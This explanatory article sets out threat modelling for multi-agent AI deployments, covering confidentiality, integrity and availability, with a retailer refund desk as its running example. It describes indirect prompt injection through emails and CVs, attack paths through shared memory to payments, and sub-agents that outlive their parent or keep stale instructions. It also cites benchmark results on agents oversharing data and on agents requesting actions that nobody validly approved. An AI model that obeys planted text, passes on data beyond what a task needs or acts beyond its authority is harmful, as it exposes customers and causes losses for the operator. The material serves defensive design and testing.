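# Threat modelling for confidentiality, integrity and availability in multi-agent AI deployments

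## Multi-agent deployments and the three security properties

Threat modelling is the study of a system's design to find how the system could be harmed, early enough that its builders can still change it. The practice began with ordinary software, but companies now also need to study groups of AI agents that divide work among themselves and have access to company databases, email or payments. The harms considered here are losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means that information, decisions and actions change only in authorised ways. Availability means that authorised users get the service when they need it.

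### Agents, orchestrators and shared memory

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans the next step. A tool is a function the agent can call to do something such as query a database, send an email or make a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads on its next turn. That text also holds the company's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever else the agent has fetched.

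A multi-agent deployment is an organisation's use of two or more separately addressable agents whose outputs affect one another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such agents as working together towards complex goals with limited human supervision. In a common arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits a task into parts, assigns them to worker agents and combines the results. The agents may also have a shared memory, which is stored text that several of them can read or write and that can outlast one task.

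A retailer might put four agents on its customer-service desk. An intake agent reads customer emails, a records agent queries the customer database, a refund agent issues payments, and an orchestrator directs the other three. All four share a memory. When a customer writes to say that a kettle arrived broken, the intake agent reads the email and stores a summary with the order number in the shared memory. The orchestrator reads the summary and requests the order from the records agent, which returns the price, the date and the customer's details. The orchestrator then instructs the refund agent to pay. A note of the outcome stays in the shared memory so that the agents have the history if the customer writes again.

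In some deployments, only an intake agent reads email from strangers and only a refund agent can send money. Content from a stranger's email can still reach the refund agent if agents summarise it and pass it on.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. In the direct form, the person talking to the agent supplies the text. In the indirect form, it arrives through a document, web page or record whose writer may never have had access to the AI system. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. In the retailer's case, the customer's email corresponds to the CV.

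David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types text into a web form and the database behind it runs that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so that nothing a visitor types can become one. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, including both the company's instructions and the stranger's email. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give instructions priority or by marking untrusted passages, but David C doubts that these measures will ever stop attacks altogether.

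The advice that follows is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. The designer should assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and ask what it could then do. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In a multi-agent deployment, the estimate should also include every tool that the injected text can reach through the other agents. The retailer's intake agent has almost no tools of its own, so an attacker who captured it would gain little unless they could reach other agents through it.

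The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated the indirect form on purpose-built applications and real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August 2026 criminals were developing indirect injection tools to use against agents. Defence has still not become routine. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) described research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A red team, the people or programs a company sets to attack its own system, may find many attacks that are mostly the same one repeated.

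### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The standard definitions come from US law. Congress adopted them in 2002 to protect federal information, and NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) added a short definition of the loss of each property. Congress replaced the original section in 2014, but the definitions remain almost word for word in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*.

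| Property | Core of the legal definition | Loss, according to NIST | A loss at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | "Preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" | Unauthorised disclosure | A reply to one customer contains another customer's address |
| Integrity | "Guarding against improper information modification or destruction" | Unauthorised modification or destruction | A false order number in the shared memory leads to a payment nobody owes |
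| Availability | "Ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information" | Disruption of access or use | The agents pass a request back and forth and no customer gets an answer |

Each property can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an office keeps its payroll file in a folder that all staff can open, and a colleague outside payroll reads it. The office has lost only confidentiality, because the figures are still correct and the payroll department can still use them. NIST gives the example of a public web server, where integrity and availability matter but confidentiality does not apply because the pages are meant for everyone. If an intruder changes the opening hours on the site, the information loses integrity, although the page still loads and reveals nothing secret. A power failure makes the page unavailable without changing its content.

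Confidentiality needs careful definition once agents are involved, because whether it has failed depends on who was authorised to have what. Most companies have settled which employees may see a customer's home address, but fewer will have asked whether the refund agent may. If that agent receives the whole customer record because that was easiest to program, there is no clear rule for deciding whether confidentiality has been breached.

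Integrity has a wider meaning in law than in everyday technical use. The legal definition includes authenticity (the information really comes from its apparent source) and non-repudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it). NIST's *integrity* glossary entry also has narrower definitions, one of which requires only that received data has not changed. A forged refund request that reaches the refund agent exactly as the forger wrote it meets that narrow definition but does not meet the legal one, because it is not authentic.

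Even the legal definition refers to information, but an agent also makes decisions and takes actions. It can pay the wrong person without changing any stored record. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide to threat modelling for AI, therefore includes the integrity of agents' actions and their effects among the things to protect, which is why the definition of integrity here covers decisions and actions. This broader definition makes it hard to classify a payment that a refund agent has permission to make but that is still improper, because the law guards against "improper" changes, while NIST's description of a loss of integrity refers to "unauthorized" ones.

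Availability is the simplest of the three properties, but it includes timeliness, so an agent that answers correctly after the customer has given up has not provided the service. The three properties are still the working framework for securing agents, as they were for older systems. NIST has proposed sets of AI security controls built around them, with one use case for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

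### Threat, vulnerability and risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and risk. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, by unauthorised access, disclosure, modification or destruction, or by denial of service. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Risk is a measure of how far a possible event endangers the organisation, and it depends on the event's likelihood and the harm it would do.

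One threat to the retailer is an email with a planted instruction to pay a refund that isn't owed. The model's inability to tell instructions from data is a vulnerability, and so is a refund agent that pays whatever the orchestrator requests without checking the order. The risk depends on how often such emails arrive, how often they work and how much each one costs the retailer. Capping refunds at $50 in the payment system reduces the risk by limiting the loss from each refund, but it doesn't change the threat or either vulnerability.

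A threat can be an accident as well as an attack. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Users lose the same service in every case. Microsoft likewise asks teams to model accidents alongside attacks, including the ordinary case of people mistaking a wrong answer for expert judgement. If the intake agent misreads an order number and the wrong customer gets the money, the retailer has an integrity failure even though nobody attacked the system.

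NIST splits likelihood into the chance that an event starts and the chance that, once started, it ends in harm, both over a stated period. For example, a retailer with a public email address cannot prevent strangers from writing to it, and should probably treat receiving at least one hostile email over a year as close to certain. Most of what it can change is the chance that such an email leads to harm.

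NIST also recommends analysing scenarios, meaning sequences of events, because some weaknesses become reachable only after someone has exploited others. This suits multi-agent deployments. If someone plants an instruction in the intake agent, the retailer loses no money until the summary carries it into the shared memory, the orchestrator acts on it and the refund agent pays. An assessor who examined each agent separately might well rate every weakness as minor.

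### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by practitioners, defines the work as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. The representation is usually a diagram. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions, whose wording took shape between 2006 and 2014:

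1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

To answer the first question, a team draws the system: agents, tools, data stores, and arrows for what passes between them. Microsoft advises drawing the system as it actually runs, which may differ from the design documents. The drawing should show how the agents' instructions and memory are combined, which outside sources feed them, which tools the agents can call, and which steps need a person's approval and what enforces that. Shostack worded the question with "working on" rather than "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change.

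That narrow scope looks risky for a group of agents. Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. If one team studied the records agent and another studied the refund agent, neither would see the path from the email to the payment, even if both did competent work. Shostack acknowledges the concern that some threats are visible only in the whole system, but answers that as the view widens, people can act on a smaller share of the findings. I think the two positions are compatible for a company about to connect a group of agents, because the links between the agents are what the team is working on.

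Shostack deliberately keeps the second question loose so that executives and engineers can both answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. The three properties give the question some structure. For each message, store and tool in the drawing, the team asks what could disclose, alter or stop it. Microsoft suggests starting from the assets, the things whose exposure, alteration or loss would do harm, and asking what the system must never do. The retailer might decide that the system must never send a payment to an account missing from the customer's record.

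Language models make this question harder to answer than for ordinary software. The same input can produce different outputs, so one passed test is weak evidence. Models also tend to comply with whatever they read, and tools and memory let one failure cause others.

The third question has the usual answers in risk management: reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The retailer could reduce the risk of false refunds by having an employee approve large ones. It could remove the risk of the agents disclosing card numbers by never giving them the numbers. Threat modelling can lead to leaving out a feature as well as adding a control.

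The fourth question began as a check on whether the team had a diagram, had found threats and had fixed them, and grew to cover whether the effort was worthwhile. In the Manifesto's version, the question is whether the job was "good enough", which Shostack finds useful for beginners but hard to judge over the long run. For agents, the standard has to allow for some successful injections. Microsoft treats some remaining risk as normal in systems whose behaviour varies, and focuses on limiting the damage.

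### Why the analysis comes before connection

NIST observes that an organisation without database software is not vulnerable to SQL injection. Similarly, agents have data to expose, records to alter and services to stop only once they are connected to an organisation's systems and customers. The agents have no customer data to disclose until the retailer gives the records agent a login. The refund agent cannot send money to the wrong account until it holds payment credentials, and there is no service to interrupt until customers depend on the desk.

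Shostack also argues for early threat modelling, because a team that discovers a problem late has fewer choices and more arguments about them. With agents, some of the harm may be irreversible by then, since the company can't take back customer data that has gone out in an email. NIST acknowledges that, at an early stage, nobody may know how well the controls will work. It also holds that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, so the company has to repeat the analysis as the agents gain access.

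Governments now give the same advice. On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, six agencies from five countries released joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

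- Privilege risks come from agents that hold more access than their work requires, or from someone who takes over an agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as permissions that the system checks once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, as well as agents that an attacker has manipulated.
- Structural risks arise from the links between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread.
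- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which agent or decision caused an outcome.

These categories describe the causes of a security failure, and a single cause can lead to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, excess privilege in the records agent could lead to a disclosed address, a deleted account or a locked database, so a team needs to list both the causes and the possible losses.

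The agencies recommend threat modelling when an organisation is planning to deploy an agent, using current attack catalogues such as those from the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS. They concede that existing catalogues focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. They also say that analysing components separately is not enough, which supports the wider of the two views on scope.

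Their strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and extend access in stages. On a plain reading, the retailer's plan does not meet this recommendation, since its agents handle personal data and pay out money. The retailer could follow the guidance by letting the intake agent sort incoming mail, with personal details removed first, while employees look up the orders and issue the refunds.

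## How participants, boundaries and attackers are drawn

An accurate diagram of the retailer's servers could still omit the route from a stranger's email to a payment. All four agents may run on one machine and call the same language model from an outside vendor. The diagram would then show a single box with encrypted connections to the mail server, the customer database, the payment service and the vendor. It would not show the dangerous path from the intake agent to the refund agent, because both agents are inside the box.

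*Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, puts inputs, tools, memory and messages between agents in separate zones. Every hand-off between zones is a trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parties with different rights or reliability. According to the slides, a diagram without these boundaries shows the system's components but is too optimistic about their security.

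### Drawing the system

The team starts by listing the participants, meaning anything in the system that can act and be addressed. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count participants by whether others can address them separately, regardless of how many models there are. Four agents that share a model therefore count as four participants, while one agent that plans, criticises and checks its own work counts as one. The retailer's participants are the four agents, the customers, the employees who supervise the desk, the payment service and the administrators of the shared memory.

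The assets come next. Under the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure for AI systems, a team traces each asset from its creation through storage, transmission and use to its deletion. For example, a customer's address enters the database with an order. When the records agent returns the order details, the orchestrator receives a copy of the address, and further copies may end up in the shared memory and the logs. The team may discover that nobody has decided when to delete those copies. Login credentials, the agents' standing instructions and the shared memory are also assets, because someone who altered them could change what the agents do.

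*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) has a useful checklist of four message events: a user's request to an agent, an agent's call to a tool, the tool's result, and a message from one agent to another. Teams can easily overlook the tool's result because the agent asked for it. But an order sent to the records agent may include a delivery note that the customer typed, so a stranger's words can reach the agent through the retailer's own database.

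The team then writes down what each agent can do:

| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on | Its rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Customers' emails | Summaries | Open the support mailbox |
| Orchestrator | Summaries and the other agents' results | Instructions to agents, replies to customers | Send email from the company's address |
| Records agent | Requests from the orchestrator | Order and customer details | Query the customer database |
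| Refund agent | Instructions from the orchestrator | A note of the outcome | Send payments |

All four can also read and write the whole shared memory. Filling in the table forces decisions, such as which agent answers customers. If the orchestrator does, one agent can both see everyone's details and email outsiders. The table also shows a second route to the money. The intake agent writes to a memory that the refund agent reads, so a planted instruction could reach the refund agent without passing through the orchestrator.

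### Marking the trust boundaries

The team draws a boundary wherever rights or reliability change. At the retailer, that includes the points where an email reaches the intake agent, where a summary enters the shared memory, where the orchestrator instructs the refund agent and where the refund agent calls the payment service. Microsoft adds a boundary inside each agent, at the step where software combines the company's instructions with the stranger's email. The team can't rely on the model to enforce that boundary, so it also needs boundaries where ordinary software can block a request.

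The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* lists controls to look for at each boundary crossing, including authentication, authorization, input validation, encryption, rate limits and logging. The retailer might encrypt and log every message to the refund agent and still have a weak boundary if the agent accepts any text that looks like an instruction from the orchestrator. A false note in the shared memory could then pass for one.

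How much trust a link deserves depends on whom the analysis is meant to protect. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which concerns users' privacy, treats the link from user to agent as trusted because the user chose to interact. It treats the link from agent to tool as semi-trusted because the tool's operator has its own data policies, and it assigns variable trust to links between agents because the user agreed only to the first agent's practices. A retailer worried about false refunds would trust the link from user to agent much less, because its users include anyone who can send an email.

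A single drawing can also blur the difference between passing on an approval and having the right to give it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, therefore map a system in three ways:

- The communication map shows who can deliver a message to whom.
- The authorisation map shows whose approval is enough for each protected action.
- The execution map shows who can request the action, and whether the tool checks the approval before carrying it out.

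The retailer's authorisation map would be blank, since nobody has decided whose approval a refund needs. Suppose the retailer now requires approval from any two of three parties: a shift manager, a finance clerk and an order-checking service. Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" of an action *x* as the size of the smallest group that can approve it:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over every group *Q* that is allowed to approve *x*

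The cut is the number of approvers an attacker must capture to produce an approval that is valid but false. It is two under the retailer's new rule, and would be one if any single approver were enough. The figure of two depends on each approver holding separate credentials and on the honest ones not approving unsupported claims. If the manager and the clerk share a login, capturing that login is enough.

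The same researchers tested four models on 48 simulated tasks, including cases where the approval was invalid. In those cases, Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. No request went through, because the tool checked every approval and rejected invalid ones. That outcome is therefore evidence about the tool's design, not the models' judgement. A false claim could still pass if captured approvers gave it valid approvals, since the tool checks who approved a claim but cannot check whether it is true.

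### Attacker positions and interfaces

A threat model should specify where the attacker starts, what they can control, how long their influence lasts, and which party and property the model protects. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions:

- Outside content: the attacker controls text or services beyond the system. A stranger emails the support address with a planted instruction.
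- User: the attacker works through an interface they are allowed to use. An employee logs in to the staff screen and asks the orchestrator for a neighbour's orders.
- Member agent: the attacker controls one or more participants. A supplier ships an update to the intake agent that puts false order numbers in its summaries.
- Shared infrastructure: the attacker controls something the others depend on. Someone with the administrator's password rewrites old notes in the shared memory.

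The survey counts the coordinator as infrastructure, so an attacker who captured the orchestrator would be in the last position even though the orchestrator is an agent. The harm an attacker can do does not depend on position alone. A thief gains more from controlling the refund agent than the intake agent, although both are member agents. Attackers can also extend their control during an attack. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, assume that an attacker has already captured one agent, for instance through an email, and study how far the harm can spread from there.

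Yang and colleagues describe that spread using six interfaces. Five are points where information, decisions or authority move through the system, and the sixth covers the checks on them.

| Interface | What happens | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A person, agent, document or message enters the system | The intake agent accepts an email from an unknown address |
| Message transfer | Information passes between participants already inside | The orchestrator asks the records agent for an order |
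| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step or another participant | A note from last week's complaint influences today's refund |
| Authority transfer and action | A participant delegates or uses a privileged ability | The refund agent pays on the orchestrator's instruction |
| Collective commitment | Separate outputs become one decision | The desk rejects a claim after the records and refund agents both judge it invalid |
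| Detection and intervention | Someone or something checks, blocks or reverses a step | An employee stops a refund and deletes the false note behind it |

The team can now write an attack as a path. The path to a false refund starts with outside content and runs through admission, state propagation and message transfer to authority transfer, where the money leaves. Yang and colleagues trace a similar path in a published attack, in which outside content passed through trusted agents to one that could run code or send email. Each step could look valid by itself because the system allowed the input, the intermediate task seemed reasonable and the final instruction came from an accepted sender. Finding the violation required tracing the instruction's origin and the authority behind it across the whole path.

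### Testing whether a failure depends on interaction

A failure in a multi-agent system may have little to do with the system having several agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of failure. An inherited failure would happen in much the same way without the interaction. An amplified failure could also happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more harmful. A composition-induced failure appears only when participants or steps combine. A structurally multi-agent failure concerns something that exists only between participants, such as collusion.

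The difference affects the remedy. An inherited failure calls for a better agent or tighter limits on its tools, and redesigning the links will do little to fix it.

Suppose the retailer sends its desk 100 test emails, each with a planted instruction to pay a refund that isn't owed, and the agents pay 30 of them. The team then removes the link between the intake agent and the orchestrator by having the orchestrator read the emails itself. The model, the payment tool and everything else stay the same. The second run could come out in several ways:

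- About 30 false refunds still go out. The failure is inherited as far as this link is concerned.
- The number falls to 10. The link was amplifying the failure, perhaps because a summary looks like a colleague's work whereas the original email is plainly from a stranger.
- No false refunds go out. The failure needed the combination of the two agents.
- The number rises to 50. The link was protecting the retailer, probably because summarising removed some of the planted instructions.

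The last result is a real possibility, since the survey notes that interaction does not always make a system less secure.

This test changes both the message's route and its wording, because removing the intake agent also removes its rewriting. Zhu and colleagues studied the two effects separately. When they changed the route but kept the final message identical, none of their 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined as at least ten percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, but no effect recurred in more than two of the four models. In one setting, switching routes reduced the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 6.7 points for Llama. The retailer should therefore add a third run in which the intake agent forwards each email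 unchanged, and should test the model it plans to use.

Removing the link doesn't work for structurally multi-agent failures. If the retailer has two agents review each large refund, it wants to protect the independence of their judgements, which it can't measure with only one reviewer. The team should keep both reviewers and change what they share. It could compare their errors when both read the same summary with their errors when each reads the original email and order.

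Published research often lacks these comparisons. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. Twenty-one studied failures that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of those included a single-agent run. Thirty-six studied effects with no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of those varied the relationship being studied. Many experiments therefore show that an attack works on a group of agents, but not that the grouping made it worse.

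### Agents that belong to others

So far the retailer has owned every agent on its diagram. In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The tier determines which controls a company can apply by itself.

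In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. The retailer sets each agent's goals and permissions, chooses the format of their messages, keeps all the logs, tests the agents together and can shut any of them down. It has authority over every control, although a vendor may have to carry some of them out.

A company can leave this tier without noticing. If a customer has an AI agent write to a retailer's support desk and argue for a refund, the system now includes an agent that the retailer does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may therefore misclassify systems built for human customers or suppliers.

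In the second tier, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a summary published by Australia's National AI Centre, gives the example of a business's agent placing a purchase order with a supplier's agent. If the retailer's orchestrator ordered replacement kettles this way, the retailer could still cap its own agent's spending, require an employee's approval and filter outgoing data. But it would now need the supplier's cooperation to inspect the supplier's agent, read its logs, change its settings or test the two agents together.

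The parties can write some of those controls into the contract, which might require joint testing, incident reports and a shared definition of terms such as "delivery". Others need shared infrastructure, such as a common identity system, a log that nobody can secretly alter, or a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final.

The retailer also can no longer reverse a mistake by itself. In one of the Gradient report's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. In practice, the buyer then has to seek a remedy through the marketplace's dispute process.

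In the third tier, agents meet in open environments with no common authority. Solomon's example is an agent that searches the web for the best price on materials and may encounter a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious. The retailer also loses the controls that depended on a contract. It can't oblige a stranger's agent to join a test, identify its owner, share a log or accept a ruling in a dispute. Some owners may adopt common standards voluntarily, but nobody can compel the others to do so.

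Identity is a particular problem there. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An agent with a bad reputation could return under another name. The retailer controls only which tools its own agent has, how much it can spend and whom it may deal with. The Gradient report advises assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

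The team can label each link on the diagram with the owner at each end and any agreement that covers it. A link with no agreement needs protection that works without the other side's help.

### Systems that change during a task

A diagram drawn before deployment may soon be wrong if agents can create sub-agents or find new partners. But when Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Customer-facing systems often had fixed stages with one agent active at a time, which a static diagram could describe fairly well. Coding agents were an exception because they already created workers to handle parts of a task in parallel.

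Cai and colleagues examined what new agents inherit in three open-source frameworks, chiefly OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent created for a continuing conversation received its parent's full context, including the chat history. By default, sub-agents also received almost all the available tools whatever their role, such as the ability to run commands on the computer. The other two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, create sub-agents only for specific tasks, which rules out some but not all of the weaknesses.

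The inherited context is a copy, so later corrections to the original don't reach it. Suppose a false note about refunds gets into the orchestrator's context at 10:00, and at 10:05 the orchestrator creates five agents to clear a backlog. An employee finds the note at 10:10 and deletes it from the orchestrator's context, but the five new agents may keep applying it. None of them appears on the diagram, so the employee may not know to check them.

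Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that created them has stopped. If the retailer stops the orchestrator and the signal doesn't reach the five extra agents, nobody is in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down everything it created, with a time limit on each sub-agent in case that fails.

New partners can move a system into another tier during a task. The Gradient report describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which planted text led an OpenClaw agent to set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. A team that had drawn every approved connection would have missed this one, because it did not exist until the attack.

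Most security tests don't cover such changes. In 42 of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the participants stayed the same, and the other two allowed limited creation of new agents under one administrator. Changing membership can also undermine a guarantee that depends on the share of hostile participants. A classical rule for group decisions tolerates faulty members as long as they make up less than a third of the group. Two hostile agents among seven are within that limit, but if one creates a hostile copy, three of the eight are hostile and the guarantee no longer holds.

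A team can partly compensate by including the rules for change alongside its drawing of the current system. For the retailer, these would cover which agents may create others, the most a new agent may do, who may connect from outside and when temporary agents must stop. Software then has to enforce the rules. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records a sub-agent's rights when its parent creates it, never grants more than the parent holds, and checks every tool call against the record. They also propose a shared log of withdrawn information, which a sub-agent would check before acting on anything it inherited. The 10:10 correction could then reach all five extra agents.

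The registry fixes each sub-agent's rights permanently, so an attacker can't expand them later. But the retailer couldn't reduce them either, and Reid and colleagues say that changing a permission during a task must interrupt the affected agents. To lower a running agent's refund limit through the registry, the retailer would have to stop the agent and create another. It could avoid this by keeping the limit in the payment system, where a change would apply from the next payment.

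## Confidentiality and the data agents pass to one another

A clinic has one agent that schedules appointments and another that verifies patients' details. When a patient asks for a follow-up visit, the scheduling agent sends the other agent the patient's complete medical record to get the details verified. Its reply to the patient contains only a date and a time, so anyone who checked only the reply would miss the disclosure. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports this pattern from an audit of real healthcare workflows.

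### Exposure, leakage and harm

Exposure means that sensitive data is present in a channel, whether or not anyone unauthorised reads it, so the clinic has exposed the record. Leakage means that the data has reached a participant or place not authorised to hold it, so whether the record has leaked depends on what the verification agent may read. Harm requires a further event, such as an employer learning the diagnosis.

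The same message could come from three clinics with different rules:

- The first clinic lets the verification agent read whole records because it also checks referrals. Nothing has leaked.
- The second lets it read only names, dates of birth and insurance numbers. The diagnosis has leaked, even though both agents belong to the clinic and no person has seen it.
- The third never decided, so nobody can say whether the diagnosis has leaked.

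The first clinic has still broken the principle of data minimisation, which is to share only what the task needs, even among trusted parties. Verifying a patient's details doesn't require a diagnosis. Confidentiality can also fail when agents share only the minimum, for example if the scheduling agent sends a patient's appointment time, and nothing else, to the wrong patient.

Minimisation matters to security because an attacker who later captures the verification agent gets whatever others have sent it. It can also be a legal duty. El Yagoubi and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection law and the "minimum necessary" standard in US health law, under which the first clinic may be at fault even though no unauthorised person saw the data.

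Removing a sensitive record from a message may not be enough to keep its contents confidential. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) distinguishes the sensitive source, its exposure inside the system, the channel someone can observe, and what they can recover from it. A request for "a chemotherapy follow-up" contains no medical record, but its reader can infer the most sensitive fact in the patient's record.

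### How AgentLeak measured leakage

AgentLeak, a benchmark released in February 2026, has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Two specialists rated each field, and it went on the allowed list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Half the scenarios contain no attack. A quarter have a weak attacker, who plants content for the agents to find, and a quarter have a strong one, who controls a tool or an agent.

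A run counts as leaking when at least one field *v* and one channel *C* satisfy

sim(*v*, content of *C*) > 0.72, where *v* is in the vault but not on the allowed list

Here "sim" is a score for how closely the channel's content matches the field. The software looks first for planted marker strings, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers. A language model then checks whether the remaining text reveals a field in other words. The language model check found 82% of the leaks, such as a message that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" in place of the diagnostic code. An expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

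The researchers ran every scenario on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. After they discarded 21 failed runs, 4,979 traces remained. Each trace is the full record of a run and pairs a single agent's attempt at a task with an attempt by two agents, a coordinator and a worker.

| Where a leak appeared | One agent | Two agents |
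|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Does not apply | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Does not apply | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between agents reduced leakage in the final output but increased it across the system as a whole. El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the coordinator also received a more structured prompt, so the reduction may not be due to the second agent.

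In 41.7% of traces, the final output was clean but a message or the memory leaked. This is a share of all traces, including those with no leak, although the paper presents it as the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss. Of the 68.9% of traces that leaked somewhere, such an audit would have missed about 60% (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

Leak rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of traces and through final outputs in 3.3%, while the rates for Mistral Large were 96.2% and 47.5%. Healthcare was the field with the highest leak rate through messages, at 87.1%.

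### What the AgentLeak figures support

The paper gives conflicting accounts of what agents may share internally. In one passage, a field can be acceptable in a message between agents but not in a saved file, so a scheduling agent may pass on a patient's name. A table of definitions, however, treats all vault data as unauthorised in internal channels, so a message containing only the patient's name would count as a leak. The formula uses the same allowed list for every channel, which fits neither account exactly. The published code is worth checking to see which rule produced the 68.8% before quoting that figure.

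Even under the more lenient rule, the benchmark mainly measures minimisation. El Yagoubi and colleagues say so, and do not claim that every case of oversharing is a breach. A trace with one leaked field also counts the same towards the rates as a trace with twenty.

Attacks do not explain the 68.8% leak rate for messages. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one, so the agents were oversharing in the course of ordinary work. The paper nevertheless attributes to attacks the gap between 68.8% and the 28% to 35% found in a smaller test, without attackers, of four agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). The runs without an attacker also weaken a criticism in *Loose Lips* (2026) that the benchmark is concerned with whether attackers can extract data, and not with what cooperating agents disclose by accident.

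A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024 and the researchers tested only pairs of agents. A company connecting seven agents built on a 2026 model can't infer its own leakage rate from these results.

### Which agents receive the data

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with more agents and some newer models. They asked whether each recipient was authorised to have the data, which comes closer to a test of confidentiality. Using the model Qwen3-32B, they compared several arrangements of agents:

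| Arrangement | Scenarios in which protected data reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| The original two agents | 0%, since there is no added agent |
| One coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that can all message each other | 44.1% to 45.6% |
| Seven agents in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9% |

As agents were added, the share of scenarios with a leak anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the leaked data reached more agents.

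The researchers added agents without extending the scenarios' permissions, so every added agent was unauthorised. A real company would presumably give a new agent some permissions. The percentages show how far data spreads when nobody restricts it, and probably overstate how often a company would break its own rules.

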